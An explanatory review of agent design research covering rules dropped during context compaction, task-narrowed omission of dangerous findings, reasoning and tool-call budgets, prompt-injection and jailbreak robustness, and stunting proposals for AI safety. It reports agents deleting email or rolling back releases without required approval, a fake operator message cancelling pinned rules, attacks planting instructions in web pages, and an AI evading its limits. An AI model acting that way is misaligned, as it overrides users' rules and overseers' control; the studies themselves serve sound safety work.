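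The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Although the compaction prompt has a section for the user's constraints, only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule requiring approval. The summary had dropped that rule in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the second half of each session, restating the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the rule was probably not the only problem. In one session, for example, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. The 100 sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each continued with five different messages, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

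### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Sessions began with one of the rules, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that would break it. A program checked the agent's final tool call. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. When the rule was never stated, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions.

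The results ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Chen had one model summarise and another act, and traced much of this variation to the model that wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The gap is large, though there were only 15 sessions for each pairing.

Violations rose most, by 50 points, for rules that an organisation makes for itself, such as a spending limit. They rose by 6 points for prohibitions on acts such as deleting a live database or revealing a customer's personal details. Because of their training, models often refuse requests for such acts whether or not the context mentions a rule. A safety test that uses only these requests would therefore detect few problems with an agent's compaction.

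Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, removed the rules from agents' shortened histories to see what the agents would do. The agents did simulated office and server work in which a prohibited action became available partway through, but a permitted way to finish always remained. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live program and wait for the release owner's approval. The shortened history kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the need for approval, and the agent went ahead without it.

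Across ten kinds of task and five models, agents took a prohibited action in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. On four of those tasks, Ying and colleagues also tested compacted histories, and found no violations in 100 runs when the history kept the rules and 87 when it omitted them. Those four tasks had, or tied for, the highest violation rates, so 62% is the better general figure.

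In an earlier set of six tasks, however, the same five models took a prohibited action in 9% of the runs where they could see the rules and had the opportunity to break them. When the harness has removed a rule from an agent's context, the agent isn't disregarding that rule and the fault is in the harness, although Ying and colleagues call all these violations "loss of control".

The three experiments fit together once the chance of losing a rule is separated from what happens next:

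| Experiment | Summaries that lost the rule | Violations without the rule | Violations with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 75% | 37% | 8% |
| Chen, 81 sessions | 78% | 40% | 0% |
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | set by the researchers | 87% | 0% |

The overall risk depends on both steps. In the inbox experiment, it is 0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 8%, or 30%. The 87% that Ying and colleagues found applies only after a rule has gone missing, so it doesn't measure how often compaction loses one.

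### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether rules survive when a history is shortened. They put one of 15 rules, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens from ordinary chats, work with tools and online research. They then shortened each history with various methods, usually to fewer than 1,000 tokens, and had a language model judge whether the rule was still there.

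On average, the methods kept 17% of the rules, but their results varied widely. Keeping the last five turns or deleting individual words preserved almost none of the rules. Summaries by openly available models kept about 9%, and summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept about half. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research histories but only 7% in chats. The low figures for chats may exaggerate the problem, because each chat history joined together more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date.

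The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software problem reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of them in the histories of coding agents that had worked on those problems.

Rules survived much better in shorter histories. With 10,000 tokens of work with tools, the best methods kept about 90% of them. A tight context cap may therefore help each compaction keep the rules, but it also causes more compactions. Under the 16,000-token cap on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol compacted three times per task on average, and 61 times in one run. If each compaction independently kept a rule 90% of the time, the rule would survive ten of them only 35% of the time. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds of compaction. When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

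Keeping the whole history is not a complete answer either. In one test, Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b write a reply or call a tool, using six rules whose violation was easy to see. These are the shares of clear responses that complied:

| What the model read | Complied |
|---|---|
| Full history that never contained the rule | 28% |
| Summary of a history that contained the rule | 32% |
| Full history containing the rule | 73% |
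| Summary with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if nobody had given it the rule. But it followed the rule far more often when the rule came after a short summary than when it had the complete history. A short context can therefore make an agent more likely to follow a rule, provided the rule is in it. The test didn't include the full history with the rule added at the end, which might have worked equally well. Chen's models, by contrast, always followed a rule in their full history, but those histories were only a few thousand tokens long.

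### Protecting the rules

The simplest remedy is pinning, in which the harness stores the rules separately and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, or 0.3% of a 16,000-token context. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed. Rules in the system message were also safe, because the harness didn't compact that message. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

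A person or program has to recognise the rules before the harness can pin them. Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint helped only partly. In the chat histories, it raised the survival rate of these constraints from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. Wang and colleagues did much better with a separate small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. The list kept 90 to 95% of the rules, and compliance in a two-choice test, where guessing would give 50%, rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The extra processing took 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message and up to 13 seconds for a chat history with hundreds.

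The list missed 12% of the rules about what the agent may do, which is the kind of rule that Yue's agent broke. It also includes only rules that the user types, so it would miss a policy in a document that the agent opens. Wang and colleagues describe how to add rules to the list but not how to remove them. If a user later allows something that was banned, the agent could have both the old ban and the new approval.

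An agent can also break a pinned rule that is still in its context. The email agent deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions despite the reminder. When Chen added a recent message with a fake operator update cancelling the pinned rules, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation lowered the rate only to 10%.

A searchable record could work for prohibitions if the harness forced the agent to use it. Before any deletion, payment or outgoing message, a program could search the history for relevant instructions and show the agent what it found. Each such action would require a search and some extra reading, and a designer would have to decide in advance which actions need the check. The search could still fail, because a rule like "ask me first" shares no words with most of the actions it covers. Belcak and colleagues didn't test their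 record on forgotten prohibitions, so its success rate is unknown. For now, pinning is much better supported by evidence and takes less work, while a record is better suited to details that are too numerous to pin.

For the most damaging actions, the harness can withhold the tool until the user approves. This protects the user even if the agent has forgotten the rule, but it also interrupts them more often.

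### Hazards outside the assigned task

An agent can also leave out something that is in its context. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares this with inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video missed someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. In a later experiment, 83% of radiologists checking lung scans for lumps missed a picture of a gorilla in the scan.

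Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule (a small lump) with eight life-threatening findings, such as a collapsed lung that puts pressure on the heart. Four models received each description three times, each time with a different instruction. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the exclusive one told the model to report only the nodule, and the open one asked for all clinically significant findings. The table gives the share of cases in which the model reported the life-threatening finding.

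| Model | Focused | Exclusive | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The exclusive instruction forbade any mention of other findings, so the zeros show only that the models obeyed. The results under the focused instruction are more worrying because it didn't forbid anything. In a repeat of the focused test, the models completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test that measured only the work-up.

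The figures for the focused instruction are probably somewhat too low, because Shin's two language-model judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response and would have missed a warning near the end. In the repeat, where the judges read the full responses, the two OpenAI models reported the finding in 19 to 20% of cases, still far below the rate under the open instruction.

Response length seems to affect whether the models mention the dangerous finding. In 24 of the cases, Shin replaced the open request with one, two or three specific questions about the nodule. With one question, responses averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models never did, so longer answers don't guarantee a warning.

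Shin also tried the 24 cases on three more powerful models. Under the focused and exclusive instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5 never did, but it often used up its output allowance on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83 to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the instruction ruled out safety warnings and counted them as failures. Greater capability therefore doesn't ensure that a model reports the finding, but a developer can evidently produce a model that gives such warnings unprompted. A user who wants only the requested answer would have trouble getting it from such a model.

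The image test was closer to the gorilla experiments. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 pictures, in different positions, to make 48 test images. The models had to either count pairs of ribs or describe everything they saw. While counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned the star in 79 to 96% of cases. Two of the 12 pictures were not X-rays and two others were duplicates, but leaving these out didn't change the direction of any result. The test shows that a task can make models less likely to report a visible object, but it doesn't show how often they would omit a real disease, because a star isn't a medical hazard.

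These results come from a single author, and no doctor assessed the responses. They also concern instructions rather than a limit on what the models could process. Shin's models received the complete description and could report the finding when asked, whereas the agent that picked ten patches of an image passed nothing from the other patches to its controller. Shin argues that the comparison with people still holds, because their blindness also comes from their task. But people who miss the gorilla don't know it was there, and these tests can't show whether a model failed to register the danger or left it out as irrelevant to the request.

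### Adding a second reviewer

Shin tested a remedy on the same 24 cases. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each one and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each report together with the original description and was told to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It caught all 24. On 24 further cases without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, none of which reported a nonexistent emergency. In one, it disputed the advice about the nodule, and in the other two it flagged missing statements that something was normal or stable.

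With so few cases, the true rates are uncertain. A reviewer that misses 10% of dangerous findings would catch all 24 about 8% of the time, and three false alerts in 24 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 32%. The perfect result is also unsurprising, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already reported nearly all such findings when asked an open question. Findings that are hard to spot in a real scan would be a much harder test.

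The reviewer adds one model call per report, and its false alerts take up people's time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain a dangerous finding that nobody asked about. A reviewer that caught all 10 and raised false alerts at the rate in this test would also produce about 124 false alerts, so doctors might start to ignore its alerts.

The reviewer must also see the original material. If it reads only the first model's report or a compacted history, it can't restore what that text leaves out. Nor can it enforce a forgotten prohibition unless someone gives it the rule. An alternative that avoids a second call is to add a line to the focused request asking for any other urgent finding. Shin didn't test this, but the models' answers to the open request suggest that it could recover many of the omissions.

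## Capping reasoning length and number of steps

An agent with the right material in its context can still reason for too long or take too many actions. Designers limit both, mainly because users pay for every token of reasoning and every tool call. Some researchers also report that models make worse decisions when they reason for longer, which would make a limit useful even if reasoning were free. But much of their evidence shows only that long reasoning and errors occur together. In experiments that varied the amount of reasoning, more reasoning often helped, including against attacks.

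### Setting a limit

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists the budgets a designer can set while a model runs, without changing its parameters: the number of attempts, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or tool calls, and how deeply it searches. In practice, designers have four main ways to limit an agent's reasoning or actions:

- They can force a stop. The harness counts the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, inserts a marker that ends the reasoning stage, followed by words that prompt a final answer. *s1* (2025) introduced a version called budget forcing, which can also lengthen reasoning. If the model tries to finish early, the harness adds the word "Wait" and lets it continue.
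- They can ask for a certain amount of reasoning, either in the prompt or through an effort setting such as low, medium or high.
- They can train the model with a length penalty, so that it learns to reason briefly.
- They can limit the number of turns or tool calls and end the run when the agent reaches the limit.

A forced stop always keeps a model within its maximum, but a model that is only asked to stay within it may go over. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models a maximum number of reasoning tokens along with a phrase such as "think harder". The models wrote more with larger budgets, but the relationship was modest.

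A length penalty works like the charge for information described earlier. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and loses 0.01 for every thousand tokens of reasoning. Another 5,000 tokens are then worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. Unlike a fixed cap, the penalty lets the model reason longer on questions where reasoning helps more. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used reinforcement learning to control reasoning length in a model called L1.

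*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) favors limiting tool calls rather than tokens for agents that search the web. The number of calls determines how much outside information the agent can get, and designers can rarely predict how many tokens a multi-step task will need.

### Cutting an agent off or telling it in advance

An agent that doesn't know about its limit can't plan for it. For example, if a question depends on two facts and the agent is limited to 20 searches, an agent unaware of the limit may use all 20 on the first fact and have to guess the second. An agent that knows the limit can accept a less certain answer about the first fact and save some searches for the second. An unexpected stop is more serious when the agent is making changes, because it could, for example, delete an old file and be stopped before writing the new one.

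A prompt can tell an agent how many calls it has left, or give it only the facts it needs to work that out. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) sets up both versions. The agent has $10,000 to spend on web searches over 500 questions, and the price of a search varies. At $100 each, it can afford 100 searches, so it has to pick the fifth of the questions that need one most. After 20 searches, one version of the prompt tells the agent that it has 80 left. The other gives it only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far.

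A stated budget can also encourage a model to use it all, as when a prompt says "think harder" and allows 4,096 tokens. Gema and colleagues therefore ran another version of their tests in which they told the models that they didn't have to use the whole budget.

### Long reasoning and hard problems

Models reason for longer about harder problems, so comparing the accuracy of long and short reasoning can be misleading unless the experimenter controls the length. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and hard ones 50% of the time after 5,000. It is less accurate when it reasons for longer, but stopping the model at 1,000 tokens might lower its accuracy on the hard questions to 20%, because it would have to answer before it had finished reasoning.

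Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but an attempt may still run long because the model made a mistake early on and is trying to recover. Cutting it off would leave the mistake in place. To find out what a cap does, researchers have to impose one or change the amount of reasoning in some other way.

### Overthinking in coding agents

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of getting feedback from the environment. A language model scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It looked for three behaviours: planning at length while doing little, issuing several actions at once without waiting for results, and giving up or declaring success without checking.

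Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason, and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. However, the score doesn't measure reasoning length, and an agent that quits early can get a high score. Smaller models also tended to have higher scores, and they might have solved fewer tasks anyway. The correlation therefore doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures or that capping reasoning would prevent them.

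In the only comparison where Cuadron and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning, more reasoning improved the agent's decisions and slightly reduced what they call overthinking. They used the effort setting of OpenAI's o1. At high effort, the model solved 29.1% of the tasks and cost $1,400 to run. At low effort, it solved 21.0% and cost $400. The average overthinking score was 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort. (The paper describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but by these figures it is about 14% higher.)

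More reasoning was expensive, however. If the runs covered all 500 tasks, low effort cost about $4 per solved task, while each additional task solved at high effort cost about $25. Cuadron and colleagues found a cheaper way to recover most of the loss. They ran o1 at low effort several times on each task and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
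| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The costs appear to leave out the judge, since two attempts cost exactly twice as much as one. With 500 tasks, the difference between 30.3% and 29.1% could easily be due to chance. The result supports limiting each attempt if the designer spends some of the savings on more attempts and has a good way to choose between them.

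Changing the harness made a larger difference than changing the reasoning effort. When o1 could call tools through its built-in format instead of writing the calls as ordinary text, it solved 47.7% of the tasks at high effort. In tests by Belcak and colleagues, newer coding agents solved far more of the same tasks, so we can infer little from these figures about how much reasoning such agents need.

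### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes a model less accurate, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In the controlled tests, they varied the model's reasoning budget. In the natural tests, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

The simplest task was a counting question with distractors. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. In the controlled tests, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and to about 80% when the distractors were computer code. In its written reasoning, the model often reached the simple answer and then returned to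 the irrelevant details.

Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on the questions with probability statements in the controlled tests, and it improved with more reasoning when the distractors were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest when there were five distractors. This happened only in the natural tests, so R1's long answers may have been long because it had already gone wrong.

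Another version of the task made simple questions look like famous puzzles. One prompt included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was only how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. In the controlled tests, adding more distractors tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. Deleting the misleading cue would be a more sensible remedy than hiding it with irrelevant text.

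Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely solved the problem. The extra reasoning was harmful when the model had only its own assumptions to reason from, much as planning far ahead was harmful when an agent's model of its environment was inaccurate.

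On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the relationship between length and accuracy depended on whether the researchers set a budget. When they did, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the budget increased, and o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. When they didn't, both models and R1 were less accurate in their longer answers. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may discourage aimless exploration. However, the longest answers also contained many attempts to resolve contradictions, which fits the idea that errors made the answers longer.

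These experiments are good evidence that extra reasoning can harm some models' decisions on some tasks, but they don't show how common such tasks are. Gema and colleagues built most of the tasks to expose particular weaknesses, and found that models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard sets of arithmetic problems. A general cap would protect a model on the counting questions but might cut off useful reasoning on other tasks.

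Longer reasoning also changed some answers to safety questions. When asked how it would feel about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1. This was the clearest pattern in 15 sets of safety questions, most of which had flat or erratic results. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

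### Inconsistent errors

A model can also go wrong in different ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance measures how much its responses differ from one another. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely scattered.

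A model's incoherence can rise even as the model becomes more accurate. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while variance stays at 0.10, total error halves from 0.30 to 0.15, but incoherence doubles from one third to two thirds.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions and software problems. The models' errors were more incoherent, meaning less predictable, on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This comparison was observational, and the tasks with longer reasoning were also harder, so the researchers then compared attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software problem by number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

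When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved. Incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Shortening an agent's reasoning to make it more predictable could therefore make it less predictable. The researchers think larger budgets may help by giving a model more room to go back and correct its errors, though the models' developers don't publish how the budgets work.

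Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence much more reliably. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it, and the bias didn't change. Averaging is easy for a multiple-choice question, but an agent that sends an email or makes a payment can't go back to the same starting point and try again. A coding agent can still make each attempt on a separate copy of the files.

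### More reasoning as a defence

Reasoning can also help a model notice an attempt to mislead it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. The attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a test closer to an agent's work, the model had to answer a question using a web page that also contained instructions planted by the attacker. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero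 in most settings.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The researchers then took the attacks that had worked at one level of reasoning and tried them at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of attacks from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
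| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. The drop from 36% to 19%, with 80 attacks at each level, is about two and a half standard errors. Beyond the third level, extra reasoning added almost no protection against attacks from other levels, so a moderate cap might have reduced protection only slightly in this test.

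The benefit largely disappeared in some tests where the rules were open to interpretation. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering would break a rule, and more reasoning did little to stop this. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules and their own grading of answers, rather than to a failure of reasoning. Designers still can't rely on longer reasoning to resolve ambiguous rules.

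Zaremba and colleagues also tried to make the models reason less, which made them easier to mislead. The method worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A tight reasoning cap could also help attackers, since it would keep reasoning at a length where attacks succeed more often. The researchers point out that a harness could flag unusually short reasoning as a sign of an attack. That would be harder if a cap made all reasoning short.

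### When the reasoning is exposed

The o1 models hide their reasoning, so Zaremba and colleagues judged an attack by the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when attackers can also see the reasoning. They used budget forcing on 12 open models, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives approximate results for individual models, and a higher figure always means greater robustness.

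| What counts as resisting | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer ignores planted instructions | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Final answer doesn't reveal a secret | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Final answer refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning doesn't follow planted instructions | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | below 20% |

The results for final answers agree with those of Zaremba and colleagues. Longer reasoning helped when the prompt contained a clear rule, such as an instruction to ignore anything in a certain block of text. It made little difference when the requests were harmful. But longer reasoning was more likely to contain something the attacker wanted. The robustness of the reasoning itself fell by about 60% for R1-Qwen-14B in the test with secrets, and by 20 to 40% for the models facing harmful requests.

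Wu and colleagues explain the decline with simple probability. If every token has at least a chance *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, then

chance of at least one harmful token in *L* tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance that the reasoning reveals one is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Even without this assumption, adding text cannot remove a secret that the model has already written. A test that counts anything harmful in the reasoning will therefore tend to favour short reasoning, even if the model later corrects itself.

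Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who can read the reasoning can get secrets or dangerous instructions directly from it. A planted instruction usually does harm only if it affects the final answer, so Wu and colleagues consider the steep fall in that test less worrying in practice. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. In a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

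The most relevant case for agents is a model that can call tools while it reasons, because those calls take effect before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make calls in their reasoning, though the models had no real tools. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87%. But a model stopped after 100 tokens may have had little time to make any calls, safe or unsafe, so a fair comparison would also count the useful calls that the short limit prevented.

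The two sets of findings are compatible. Zaremba and colleagues say that a safe response requires the model to tell instructions from other text, suitable rules to exist, and the model to know those rules and apply them to the case. Their work suggests that more reasoning helps the model apply the rules. More reasoning can't supply a missing rule, and it doesn't make text or tool calls safe if they take effect before the model finishes.

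*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If so, a cap on reasoning would take more protection from a robust model than from a weak one. The designer of a weak model would do better to train it against attacks before extending its reasoning.

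### Limits on tool calls

Liu and colleagues measured both success and cost as they changed the number of tool calls an agent could make. Their agents answered difficult questions with one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages. Each tool had its own limit, and a run ended when the agent gave its answer or used up either allowance. They calculated the cost of a question as

cost = price of all tokens + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

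The two parts are linked because every tool result adds text the model has to read. The table below gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. The last row adds a tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many are left after every tool result.

| Limit per tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
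|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Tightening the limit from 100 to 10 nearly halved the cost but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, a loss of almost a fifth of the agent's correct answers. Each correct answer cost about 79 cents with a limit of 100 and 50 cents with a limit of 10. The additional correct answers with the higher limit cost about $2 each, so whether the lower limit was worthwhile depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

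Raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the average number of searches, yet accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Some of that gain may be chance, since accuracy with a limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. The agents mostly stopped long before the higher limit because they judged that they had a good enough answer or were stuck.

The agent made better use of a tight limit when a tracker told it about its budget. With ten calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as the agent achieved without a tracker at a limit of 100. Liu and colleagues emphasise that this cost 31% less than the run with the higher limit. At the same limit of ten, however, the tracker raised the cost by 31%, because knowing its budget led the agent to use more of its allowed calls.

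The tracker also helped when the limit was 100. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of model and question set. Many of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to make all nine positive.

These tests don't show that the count of remaining calls itself made the difference. The tracker began with advice on using the tools at different budget levels, and every later message included an instruction to make the best use of available resources. That encouragement might have helped without the count. In a related test, the harness prompted agents to keep searching whenever they proposed an answer with calls remaining. This improved accuracy up to a point, and adding the tracker improved it further.

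Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a fuller system around the budget. It keeps a list of completed, failed and unfinished steps so that the agent doesn't repeat a search. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate step checks it against each part of the question. The agent then accepts the answer, searches further in the same direction or changes direction, depending on how many tool calls remain. Liu and colleagues report that BATS achieves higher accuracy than competing methods, with fewer tool calls and lower costs. The improvement reflects the planning and checking as well as knowledge of the budget.

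*CliffCompaction* found that coding agents take more steps when the harness shortens their history, so an agent that rarely reaches its step limit with its full history may be cut off once its context is capped. Designers who use both limits need to test them together.

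## Processing limits as a safety measure

Most of the limits described so far are meant to save money or improve decisions. Some researchers have instead proposed limiting an AI's memory or thinking speed because this might make it less able to do harm. Such a limit has to make the AI less capable, which designers of ordinary agents try to avoid.

### Stunting and artificial stupidity

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "stunting" for limiting an AI's abilities or information to make it safer. A developer might run the AI on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict the information it receives. Bostrom argued that an AI stunted too little may still be clever enough to get around its limits, while one stunted too much is just another weak piece of software. He also doubted that anyone could keep a very capable AI ignorant, because it might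 infer a lot from small clues such as its own code.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, put numbers on the idea. They took the name from the deliberate mistakes that programmers add to chatbots and video game characters to make them seem human. Their aim was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, that is no more capable than an average person. They started from estimates of human limits:

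| Resource | Human estimate | Proposed limit for an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | About 7 items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Retrieval from memory | No clear estimate | Slower than a person's |
| Time to process a complex image | Up to 0.1 seconds | An artificial delay that depends on the image |
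| Time to make a choice | Grows with the uncertainty among the options | The same |
| Operations per second | At most about 10¹⁷ | No more than a person's |

Psychologists found in reaction-time experiments that the time a person needs to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the options, a relationship called Hick's law. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit and eight have 3 bits, so the part of the delay that depends on the options would be three times as long with eight.

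The storage figure of 10⁷ bits comes from Alan Turing, who guessed in 1950 that it might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered more than 10 gigabytes unsafe because an AGI could then carry a copy of Wikipedia and consult it at any time. (By their own figure, Wikipedia's compressed text takes up 12 gigabytes, so it wouldn't quite fit.)

Storage is a poor measure of what a modern AI can do. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is over the limit. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which is within the limit, and it can still do most of the same things. Turing's 10⁷ bits would hold only 625,000 parameters at 16 bits each, far too few for any of the language models in the experiments above.

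Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognised that hardware limits alone aren't enough. Bostrom had distinguished an AI that thinks like a person but faster from one that thinks better, and slow hardware limits only speed. The brain may also use its operations inefficiently, so an AI could do more with fewer operations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore assumed that other measures would stop the AGI from rewriting its own code or buying computing power online. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) repeated most of the limits and the warning that hardware limits alone aren't enough.

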